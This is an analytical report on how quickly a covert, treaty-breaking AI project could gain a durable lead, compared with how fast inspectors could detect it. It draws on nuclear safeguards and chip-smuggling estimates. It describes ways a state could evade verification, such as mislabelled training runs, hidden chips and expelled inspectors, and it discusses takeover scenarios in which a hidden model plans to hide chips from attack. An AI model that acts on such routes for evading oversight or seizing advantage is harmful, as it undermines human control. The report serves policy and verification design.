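# Estimating how fast covert AI training turns into a durable strategic lead

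## The two clocks: time to a lead and time to detection

Several research groups have proposed that states limit the development of advanced AI by treaty, with the United States and China as the first parties. No such treaty exists yet. The standing objection is that one party could sign and then secretly continue AI development in breach of the treaty (a *covert project*) while its rival (the *compliant side*) keeps to the limits. The strength of this objection depends on how long the covert project needs to gain a lead that the compliant side can no longer undo, and how long the compliant side needs to detect the project and respond effectively.

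### What an agreement would restrict, and how a party could cheat

Most proposals limit AI by limiting computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets two thresholds for training, the process of adjusting a model on huge amounts of data. The thresholds are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would have banned it.

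Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a ceiling on computation would not stop progress by itself, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) or that would undermine the inspections. Other schemes let AI develop much further before pausing it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as a test case. In that scenario, the pause comes only in 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts.

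A cheater has two basic options, which follow from how *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides up the inspector's job. It can run data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that it never declared, or it can do forbidden work inside data centres the inspectors already know about. To hide that work, it can misdescribe a job (logging a training run as customer service, for example) or leave the job out of the records.

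The difference affects both clocks. A hidden data centre needs a building and a power supply before it can start training. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre allows 12 months. Secrecy would presumably slow either. Forbidden work in a declared centre can start at once, but inspectors may be on site. A covert project might also use many small data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one, which is partly why they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings.

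### Computing power and what it buys

*Compute* means computing power, including the chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Since chips differ, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. Ten thousand chips that are each twice as powerful as an H100 make 20,000 H100e. The conversion is approximate because the relative performance of two chips depends on the task.

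An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a real run achieves 40% of that, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 80 chip-years, or about a month on 1,000 H100e. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site. A group that stayed at that limit would need about five years for one run at the banned scale of 10^24 FLOP.

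Laboratories use compute not only for training but also for experiments to find out how to build the next model. In a month, the same 1,000 H100e could do one large training run or a thousand small trials of new methods, each on one chip. A covert project needs both, and a treaty designed to detect large runs may miss the small trials entirely.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given amount of computation yields with the methods known at the time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^24 in two years and fall below the threshold. The size of the chip cluster that inspectors have to worry about shrinks at the same rate. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design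 behind current language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold on its own.

*Effective compute* is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A covert project that holds 10,000 H100e and has tripled its efficiency since the treaty began has the effective compute of 30,000 H100e using the old methods. A count of hidden chips is therefore not enough to determine how fast a covert project moves.

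### The central test

Let T be the *time to lead*, the months from the start of cheating to a durable lead. Let L be the *detection latency*, the months from the start of cheating to a finding on which the compliant side will act. Let R be the *response delay*, the months from that finding to a countermeasure that works. The compliant side is safe if

L + R < T.

Subtracting R from both sides gives the *response window*, W = T − R, and detection is useful only if it comes within that window. If the covert project needs 24 months and a countermeasure takes six, the window is 18 months, so a finding in month 19 is too late. "Safe" here means only that cheating does not win the race. The covert project might still cause an accident on the way.

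Both L and R are longer than they first appear. If an analyst notices a suspicious power line in month 4, but ministers want proof and get it in month 15, the detection latency runs to month 15. The response delay continues after the decision to act. Scher and colleagues envisage a response that starts with diplomacy and sanctions and escalates, if necessary, to disrupting the project directly. Each of these measures takes time to have an effect, as does restarting one's own paused programme.

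The test comes from nuclear arms control. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States in the 1980s on the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, called verification effective if his side would be "able to detect such violation in time to respond effectively" (quoted in New Paradigms Forum, *FMCT Verification*). Gottemoeller (2020), in *The New START Verification Regime*, applied his definition to a later treaty on long-range weapons that she had helped negotiate, and set the deadline at the point when the cheater gains a strategic advantage. For AI, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that an agreement resting on verification alone becomes unstable if key states believe a short breach could bring a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. With near-real-time checks, the breach would have to succeed within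 hours.

T, L and R are all uncertain, so each is a probability distribution, a range of values with a chance attached to each, and the test gives the probability that L + R is less than T. Using averages instead can mislead badly. In an invented example, time to lead is equally likely to be 12, 24 or 48 months, which averages 28, and the response delay is six months. The *detection rate*, the chance that a still undiscovered project comes to light in a given month, is 5%, so the average latency is 20 months. On these averages the compliant side passes the test, since 20 + 6 is less than 28. But subtracting the response delay from each time to lead leaves 6, 18 or 42 months for detection. The chance of detection within W months is 1 − 0.95^W, which gives 26%, 60% and 88%. These average 58%, so a treaty that looked safe on the averages gives the cheater about a two in five chance of success.

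The terms also depend on one another. A bigger covert project goes faster, which shortens T, but it uses more chips, electricity and people, which probably shortens L. An estimate that draws T and L independently will include unlikely combinations, such as huge projects that nobody notices and tiny ones that inspectors find in a week.

### Where the method comes from

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, has run a version of this calculation for decades. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the agency's model agreement with member states, which aims at "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and at deterring diversion by the risk of early discovery. In 1977, an advisory group set numerical values for these terms. The agency accepted the values as provisional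 guidelines for planning inspections, and they have barely changed since.

The method has three parts. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material with which one cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. The *conversion time* is how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal components. The *timeliness goal* is the target for detecting a diversion, and it sets how often inspectors must come. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) gives these figures:

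| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in compounds or unused fuel | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in irradiated (used) fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

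The conversion times deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that the state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the process with dummy parts, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. An estimate for AI also has to assume what the cheater prepared before the clock started. The goals in the table apply unless the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared material, in which case it can relax them.

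When the IAEA plans its checks of nuclear accounts, it also sets a probability of detection, using 90% where it wants a high probability and 20% where a low one is enough. It usually limits the probability of a false alarm to 5% or less. The newer IAEA glossary, from 2022, describes performance targets in almost exactly the form of the central test, as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a set period. False alarms would matter at least as much under an AI treaty, because a wrong accusation could end it. A government that fears making a wrong accusation will wait for better evidence, which increases its detection latency.

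Even the nuclear numbers are disputed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, reports that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg, and estimates that adopting the lower figure would about double the number of inspections. Cochran objects to the one-month detection goal. He finds the estimate of 7–10 days reasonable, since by his estimate Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He concludes that a one-month goal is too slow to catch the diversion and also too short for diplomatic pressure to stop it. In the notation above, the IAEA's rule sets L roughly equal to T and leaves no room for R.

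The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to lengthen T instead. It focused on *breakout time*, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the limits on enrichment capacity and the uranium stockpile meant that, for at least ten years, Iran would have needed at least a year to do this. The deal did not explicitly mandate that figure, as an earlier edition of the report notes; it followed from the limits. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, later explained that the year was meant to allow time to generate an international response, so R was part of the design from the start.

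Iran's breakout time did not stay at a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated breakout time at "probably less than one week". State Department officials judged that even a return to the limits would no longer restore a full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. I would expect the same of a covert AI project that stops when caught, because it keeps its algorithms.

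Breakout time also covered only one of the two ways Iran could cheat. The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but the US government long thought a covert site was more likely. Inspectors can also lose their access. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), in November 2026 Iran was still keeping them out of the sites bombed the year before and out of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan.

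Scher and colleagues apply the idea of breakout to AI and raise it as a concern about their own draft agreement. As long as the chips exist, a country that abandons the agreement might move quickly and leave the others little time to stop it. If the parties scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The length of T therefore depends partly on what negotiators choose.

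No inspectorate has settled how many H100e, or how capable a model, would give a state a decisive advantage, so AI has no agreed significant quantity. The speed of conversion also keeps changing. In Gan's model, the time a rival needs to catch a paused leader falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over a two-year pause, because compute keeps growing.

### The steps of the estimate

1. Decide what counts as a durable lead. The starting gap matters here: Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a Chinese covert project would first have to make up that distance, and an American one would start with it in hand.
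2. Estimate how many H100e the covert project could hold, in hidden sites and in declared ones.
3. Estimate how fast its algorithmic efficiency would rise, from its own research and from methods that reach it from outside.
4. Estimate how much AI systems themselves would speed up that research.
5. Combine these into months. The yardstick is an open research effort at full speed, the *reference programme*: take the months it would have needed to reach the chosen capability, and work out how much longer the covert project needs. The result is a distribution for T.
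6. Estimate the detection rate, first from the record of secret weapons programmes and then from the methods proposed for AI in particular. This gives a distribution for L.
7. Subtract the response delay from T and compute the chance that L falls inside the window that remains.
8. Vary the inputs one at a time to find which of them move that chance most.

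## Decide what counts as a durable lead

The time to lead depends on what counts as a durable lead. There are four serious candidates for this end point, and the choice among them can change the estimate by years.

### Four possible end points

The earliest candidate is the moment when the covert project's best model passes the best model the compliant side had when it stopped. Anyone with access to both models can test for this by giving them the same problems. But the lead at that moment is zero, and the compliant side might be back in front within weeks if it resumed work at full speed.

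A stricter end point is a lead of fixed length, such as 12 months. The compliant side would then need 12 months of full-speed work to reach the covert project's current position. A fixed lead is convenient because analysts already measure gaps between countries in months. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), for example, the American AI developer Anthropic urges the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it also argues in the paper for tighter chip controls on its Chinese competitors.

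The end point could instead be the full automation of AI research, when AI systems find new methods and train their successors without human researchers. A lead may then compound, because better AI does research faster. The project also no longer needs to recruit scientists and keep them quiet.

Finally, one can count a lead as durable only once the cheater holds military or economic superiority that its rival cannot reverse. This is the outcome governments fear, and it is durable by definition, but it is the hardest to recognise in advance.

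Suppose a covert project starts seven months behind, the gap Finke assumes for China, and works at half the speed of the reference programme, which would have needed another 18 months to automate research. (The half speed and the 18 months are invented.) The covert project passes the halted frontier after 7 / 0.5 = 14 months, is 12 months ahead after (7 + 12) / 0.5 = 38 months, and automates research after (7 + 18) / 0.5 = 50 months. Irreversible superiority takes longer still. The project's time to lead is therefore just over one year or more than four, depending on the definition.

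In the example, the lead is durable only if the cheater can use it before the compliant side catches up. If the covert project works at a fraction s of the reference speed and is H months ahead, a compliant side that resumes at full speed gains 1 − s months on it every month and draws level after H / (1 − s) months. At half speed, a 12-month lead lasts 24 months. *The polarity problem*, a draft about whether one AI system would come to dominate, similarly compares how fast the first powerful system gains power with how long the second takes to appear. The best reason to treat automation as the end point is that automated research could push s above 1, and the compliant side would then stop gaining, at least until it automated its own research.

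### Decisive strategic advantage

The literature's term for irreversible superiority is *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an actor has one if its advantage is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The usual route in these discussions is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that nobody else can keep up.

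People disagree about whether anyone has ever held such an advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of the online reading group that Grace (2014) ran on Bostrom's book, one participant proposed the American atomic monopoly of 1945. Another answered that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its army, territory and industry in 1941–42 and would hardly have collapsed after a few of its cities were bombed. The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas by a few hundred men was also suggested, but someone replied that it owed much to disease and large numbers of local allies. If people can't agree about cases whose outcomes are known, an intelligence agency will struggle to tell when AI has given a rival such an advantage.

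The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted in the same discussion that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised the world, and a covert project is designed to produce that surprise. Short of such a jump, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, and that others were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets by force than the company was to plunder the rest of the world. The argument about seizure is weaker when the project belongs to a state with an army.

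Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that gaining such an advantage doesn't require a sudden jump. He started from Christiano's own picture of the future as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He claimed that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the original Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world, since iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in this kind of future.

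Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had mixed up two ways to measure a lead, by the ideas that only the leader has and by the time the follower needs to catch up. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in distance as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research speeds up both projects, and the gap in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead through a period of such acceleration is then almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years was in the twentieth century. He still held that a short lead would be enough, but he no longer thought it likely that a leader could keep one when many projects contribute to progress.

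A treaty helps the cheater keep its lead. The compliant side has stopped, and if the restrictions on research work, there is little public research to help it advance. The covert project produces most of its new ideas itself, so the spread of ideas, which erodes leads in an open race, has little effect until the compliant side restarts. Growing stocks of chips can still shorten a lead, as they do in Gan's model.

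A country might also come to dominate peacefully, by outgrowing the rest of the world. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers an economy in which AI and robots do the work, so output can be spent on more labour, which produces more output. In his simple model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. A country that starts with output Y₀ has output Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) at time t, where k is a constant, so a larger country pulls away from a smaller one. With trade, a country with a quarter of world output, as the United States has now, would lose this advantage because the others could form a larger bloc. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is possible, since a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take the American share to about 70%.

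The objection he takes most seriously is that followers will copy the leader. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A covert project faces a further difficulty because it cannot sell its AI or rebuild the economy around it while staying secret, so growth on this scale begins only after the project comes into the open.

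In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economies to study when a head start becomes permanent dominance. One economy gets an early advantage in AI technology, deployment and hardware that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The economies converge in about a fifth of runs, regardless of how long the head start lasts. A longer head start mostly makes the outcome more extreme. When investment adjusts quickly, the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month advantage and 62% with a 24-month advantage.

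These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for one parameter, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. The parameter sets whether a technological lead feeds itself, and he draws it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5. About five draws in eight are therefore positive, and any positive value makes the two economies diverge. His results on timing are more useful. In an intelligence explosion, a government that waits for clear economic dominance usually responds too late. When the follower responds once the leader has five times its income, the strongest countermeasures prevent the hundredfold gap in 12% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology, against 93% of the others.

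### How long leads last now

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American systems.

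*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, give another measure of how quickly capability spreads. Epoch AI estimates that the best of them have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, while Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months. The estimates differ partly because of the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, even unintentionally, so the longer gap is probably more accurate.

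In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might be gone. The model had overtaken Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a widely watched text ranking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) looked at the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published and found that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Since Moonshot chose the tests, this looks more like an American lead of a few months than no lead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the gap as 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index, but a gap in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising.

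All these figures compare the released models of two sides that are racing each other. They measure how quickly a follower catches up with a leader whose products it can buy and whose papers it can often read, so a hidden lead would probably last longer.

### Why a secret model is harder to copy

One way to catch up is *distillation*. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer gains much of the stronger model's ability without having to work out how its rival achieved it. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet had all accused China of doing this. He estimated that Chinese models were about half a year behind. An announcement can also help a follower. According to Forethought, when OpenAI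 presented o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, a published graph of performance against computation made similar systems much easier to build.

Distillation requires access to the model, which a covert project does not offer to customers. Lohn observes that Anthropic did not offer its model Mythos for general use, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The compliant side would be in a worse position than China, because it might not know the covert model existed.

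A thief could take the model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that make up the model, or the methods used to produce them. Stolen weights could erase a lead almost immediately if the thief has enough chips to run them. They would also prove the breach, so the theft would count as detection. Stolen methods take longer to use. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb.

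Leaks may become rarer as AI replaces the staff. A commenter replying to Davidson under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human holds the sensitive knowledge and no human spy can get in. In that case, even a small nation might outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacks it or cuts off its trade. But this protection requires full automation, and for most of the time to lead, the covert project still depends on people who could leak its secrets.

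### Turning a model into power

A model in a hidden data centre has no effect until someone uses it, and a covert project may have too few chips to use it widely. How much that limits the cheater depends on the kind of power it wants. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence survives, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns deterrence too. A cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure could bring subnuclear dominance and needs little beyond software. Anthropic expects that a state could field new AI capabilities for cyberattack or targeting within weeks. A strategic monopoly might take a missile shield, or sensors that find every submarine, and those have to be built where others can see them. Factories are also slow to build, and Sytsma estimates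 that a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's post on Plan A argued over how much protection this gives. In that scenario, governments slow the discovery of new methods but let the number of chips and robots grow. One commenter proposed instead destroying a large share of the world's AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. One author replied that this might increase the advantage from cheating. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little geostrategic advantage under Plan A, but it might gain much more in a world without a chip industry. By 2040, it could have made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

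The commenter was less worried. He thought it more than 70% likely that espionage would uncover such a project, and expected that governments serious enough to destroy their own chip industry would then bomb it. He also thought that most chips fail after about five years, which would leave the project short of replacements. To gain power by the usual route, even a smarter AI would have to build robots, then more chips and fleets of drones. In a world without advanced computing or robotics, others would notice this and attack. He argued that under Plan A, the cheater could skip this build-up because robots and drones would already exist. A hidden model could plan how to move a few per cent of the existing chips out of easy bombing range and then combine them with those robots and drones.

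The two arguments are about different stages. The author is mainly concerned with how a hidden stock of chips compares with everyone else's while the project develops its model, and the commenter with what the model could take over afterwards. Both can be right. Destroying chips would then make a hidden stock more valuable but make it slower to turn that stock into power. The author did not think the overall answer was obvious.

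A state also has a simpler option than the one the commenter describes. It controls the declared data centres on its own territory, so it can expel the inspectors and load the secret model onto the chips there. The compliant side would know at once, but would have to act before the cheater got results. Conversion could therefore take weeks where chips and robots are plentiful, and years where a treaty has removed them. Unlike a rapid seizure of existing data centres, a long build-up also gives the compliant side another chance to detect the project.

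For an estimate in months, full automation of research is the most practical end point, with conversion time added as a separate term. Passing the halted frontier is too early an end point, since a faster rival soon catches up, and proof of irreversible superiority may come too late for a useful response. Anthropic warns that talk of a race wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, so the estimate is worth repeating with the other end points.

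| End point | Evidence that the project has reached it | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the halted frontier | The covert model beats the compliant side's last model on private tests | Treating a lead of zero as durable, which makes the time to lead too short |
| A fixed number of months ahead | Dated test results show how long the compliant side would need at full speed | Assuming that a month's lead is always worth the same, or that lags from an open race apply to a secret one |
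| Full automation of AI research | AI systems develop and train better successors without human researchers | Counting the start of faster research as victory, and ignoring limits on chips and the time needed for conversion |
| Superiority that a rival cannot reverse | Working weapons or defences defeat the rival's deterrent, or the cheater's bloc produces over half of world output and can keep its technology from spreading | Waiting for proof until no response can work, and overlooking sudden use of existing chips |

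## Estimate the computing power a covert project could hold

The computing power of a covert project is a sum, with each term measured in H100e:

covert compute = chips hidden before the agreement + chips diverted afterwards + chips made in secret + declared chips put to forbidden work − chips that fail

Most public research on these terms is about China, because the United States restricts AI chip exports and analysts want to know how well the restrictions work. The worked figures below are therefore for a Chinese project.

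### The stock a cheater can draw on

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Only about 12 to 16 million were running, because buyers need months to install new chips. The total sold had tripled in a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario that sets out Plan A, has the total reaching about 200 million by the start of 2029. That looks cautious, because the group's earlier forecast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, projected 100 million by the end of 2027, and a total that kept tripling each year would pass 200 million early in 2028.

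ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's part at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of the chips | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented remotely, in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

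A covert project could not rely on the rented chips, because the countries that host them could cut off access. That leaves about 1.8 million H100e inside China, or 9% of the world's stock. A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations a second). If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 1.6 million H100e, which roughly agrees with the 1.8 million estimate.

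Chip counts can be misleading. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced arithmetic performance that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Together these chips amount to only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. The H100e figure therefore understates the chips' value to a project that relied on AI systems to do its research.

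### What is known about smuggling

Smuggled chips are the best evidence of how much hardware can go missing while a government is trying to track it. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though they wrote that the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, they had put the chance of the 2024 total exceeding 12,500 at only 50%.

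The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is higher again. Its median is 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100e of chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing and scales that total up to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells, which gives a median of 700,000. Combining the two estimates narrowed the range, but both rely on some of the same press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

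The scaling factor matters most, and it is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diverted compute is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two allegations make up nine-tenths of the 282,000. The larger allegation involves servers from the American company Supermicro. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to route them to China, and he has pleaded not guilty. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of the servers in China. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to news of this case.

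Far fewer chips are directly documented. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and corporate records, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports just 56 restricted chips in university contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. At the prices reported in other cases, the shipments and contracts together come to a few hundred chips. The gap shows how much of the larger estimates is extrapolation, but I don't think it refutes them, because C4ADS was tracing individual transactions, not measuring the market.

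Dealers sold the 660,000 smuggled H100e to many buyers, often in lots of a few hundred, so a government would have to collect them before it could use them in a covert project. They still matter because smuggled chips are missing from the sales records that inspectors would use to draw up their first inventory.

### Chips hidden before the agreement

The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that the American government carries out its side of Plan A competently. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e, before adjusting for the chance of detection.

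If the world stock is 200 million H100e, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with a median of 1.5 million (0.75%). In the scenario branch where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e (0.25%). That is well inside the interval but only a third of the median, so a reader who takes it as the group's central estimate will assume too small a project.

*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, puts the share of chips that the two governments could trace at 98.5%. The remaining 1.5% would be 3 million H100e, twice the median. But the essay also describes the United States as confident that "at least" 98.5% of China's chips are under inspection, so the 1.5% is most likely the pessimistic end of the interval, 1.4%, rounded up. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, put the share in large, declarable data centres at about 99%.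 That leaves about 1%, which is closer to the median.

The essay also applies the 98.5% to all existing chips in one place and to China's chips in another. If China still had 9% of the world's stock on its soil in 2029, it would hold 18 million H100e, and 1.5% of that is only 270,000. The AI Futures Project gives its own interval as a share of world compute, so it is safer to use the larger estimate, which takes 1.5% of the world's stock.

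Public information today is not enough to trace as many as 98.5% of chips. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data on chip ownership and the locations of large data centres. It gives a world stock of 20.2 million chips, although the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100 equivalents (H100e). Known facilities house 15% of this stock, and known companies own 78%, or 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for.

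A million H100e is 5% of the stock, more than three times the 1.5% in the essay. To close the gap, inspectors would need customer records from Nvidia, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and others. Their task is easier because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute. But the opening inventory has to succeed. If 5% were still missing in 2029, that would be 10 million H100e, though presumably divided among many holders.

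Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is another reason to leave the upper end open. Its median, 3% of world compute, is twice the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. The two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because many smuggled chips are probably in commercial data centres that China would declare. But if China declared only half of the smuggled chips, the undeclared half would still be at about the top of the interval.

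An American covert project would start from a much larger stock. If the United States had access to 150 million of the 200 million H100e, hiding 1% would give the project 1.5 million. But most American chips are in the very large data centres of a few well-known companies, where a missing 1% might be easier to notice.

### What a project could add later

An agreement would put inspectors in chip factories and audit where each new chip goes. Export controls are weaker, but smuggling under them gives a starting point for estimating leakage. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025 alone, when the world's stock grew by about 13 million, so some 3.6% of new compute leaked. If a treaty cut that rate by nine-tenths while the world made 100 million H100e a year, 350,000 a year would still leak. This is a drawback of letting chip production grow under an agreement, as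 Plan A does.

Secret manufacturing adds much less. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that advanced AI chip factories are too large and complex to build covertly today, and they expect this to hold for some years. Even China's open production is small. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, against 2.96 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is about 3% of what the four American companies in the ranking shipped. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's newest chips at under 1% of American competitors' capacity. A secret plant with a tenth of Huawei's output would make about 53,000 H100e a year once built.

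Forbidden work on declared chips could matter more, because the declared stock is so large. China might hold 18 million H100e in 2029. One per cent of that is 180,000, and 5% is 900,000, which is more than the whole hidden stock in the scenario's covert branch. The AI Futures Project's interval covers only diverted chips, so any misuse of declared chips would be additional. I know of no measurement of how much misuse inspectors would miss. Koopmanschap and Barten expect continuous monitoring, backed by the power to shut a site down, to prevent violations at monitored sites, which would make the additional amount close to zero.

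### Failure and ageing

Estimates of the world's chip stock mostly ignore dead chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* makes no explicit allowance for retired hardware, because the stock grows so fast that old chips hardly affect the total. It describes a chip's lifetime as several years and notes that the exact figure is disputed. Dead chips matter more in a hidden stock, which may not grow at all. With an average life of five years and steady losses, a project would lose 20% of its original chips each year, and 500,000 H100e would shrink to 200,000 in three years. A covert operator also cannot send broken chips back to Nvidia. Losses could be slower, however, because the operator can use parts from some machines to repair others, and because five years may be too short an estimate.

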